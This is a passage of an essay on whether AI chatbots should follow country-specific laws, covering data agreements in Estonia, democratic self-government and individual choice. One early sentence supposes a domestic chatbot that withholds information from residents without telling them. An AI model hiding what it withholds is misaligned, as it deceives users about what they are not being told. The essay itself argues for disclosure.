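The law requires some country-specific behaviour. A company has to obey the laws of any country it operates in or leave, and many of those laws protect users, for instance by restricting what a company may do with their data. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, OpenAI had to sign a data-management agreement with the Estonian government to offer ChatGPT in the country's schools, and Google had to sign one too. Deciding whether to comply with a restrictive law can be difficult, because if the developer withdraws, residents may be left with a domestic chatbot that withholds more information without telling them.

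A legal duty explains why a developer complies, but it doesn't make the law just. If a law required the model to report users who criticised the government, OpenAI's limits on persecution and surveillance would oblige it to refuse, and so would any rule that treats human rights as a minimum. Many laws, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, fall between that case and data protection, and people disagree about whether they are censorship or reasonable. Disclosure helps with these laws because it lets the developer obey them without deceiving the user about it.

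The strongest argument for country-specific rules is democratic self-government. Parliaments already decide what broadcasters may show and what pharmacists may sell, and few people think a global consumer poll or a company in San Francisco should decide instead. If R's parliament debates how chatbots should talk about elderly care, hears from carers and families, and passes a law, that law has a better claim to authority in R than any weighted average of answers from P, Q and R. Voters who dislike the law also have a better remedy, since they can replace the people who passed it.

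This argument is weaker the less democratic the country is, because a government's wishes are weak evidence of its residents' wishes if they can't vote it out or criticise it safely. Even after a fair vote in R, some choices may still belong to the individual. Most democracies protect some of these from the majority, and how to care for one's father could plausibly be one. A law that set a default each user could change would leave room for both the majority's decision and individual choice, whereas a law that forbade the model to discuss care homes at all would not.

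Self-government also requires some choice of supplier. Estonia's education ministry wanted a European chatbot for its schools and began negotiating with the French company Mistral, but a ministry official told The Innovator that Mistral's product wasn't ready to offer what the ministry wanted. The ministry says it is still willing to negotiate with any European developer whose model meets its criteria. Until one does, even an elected government has to negotiate with companies abroad over the chatbot its pupils use.
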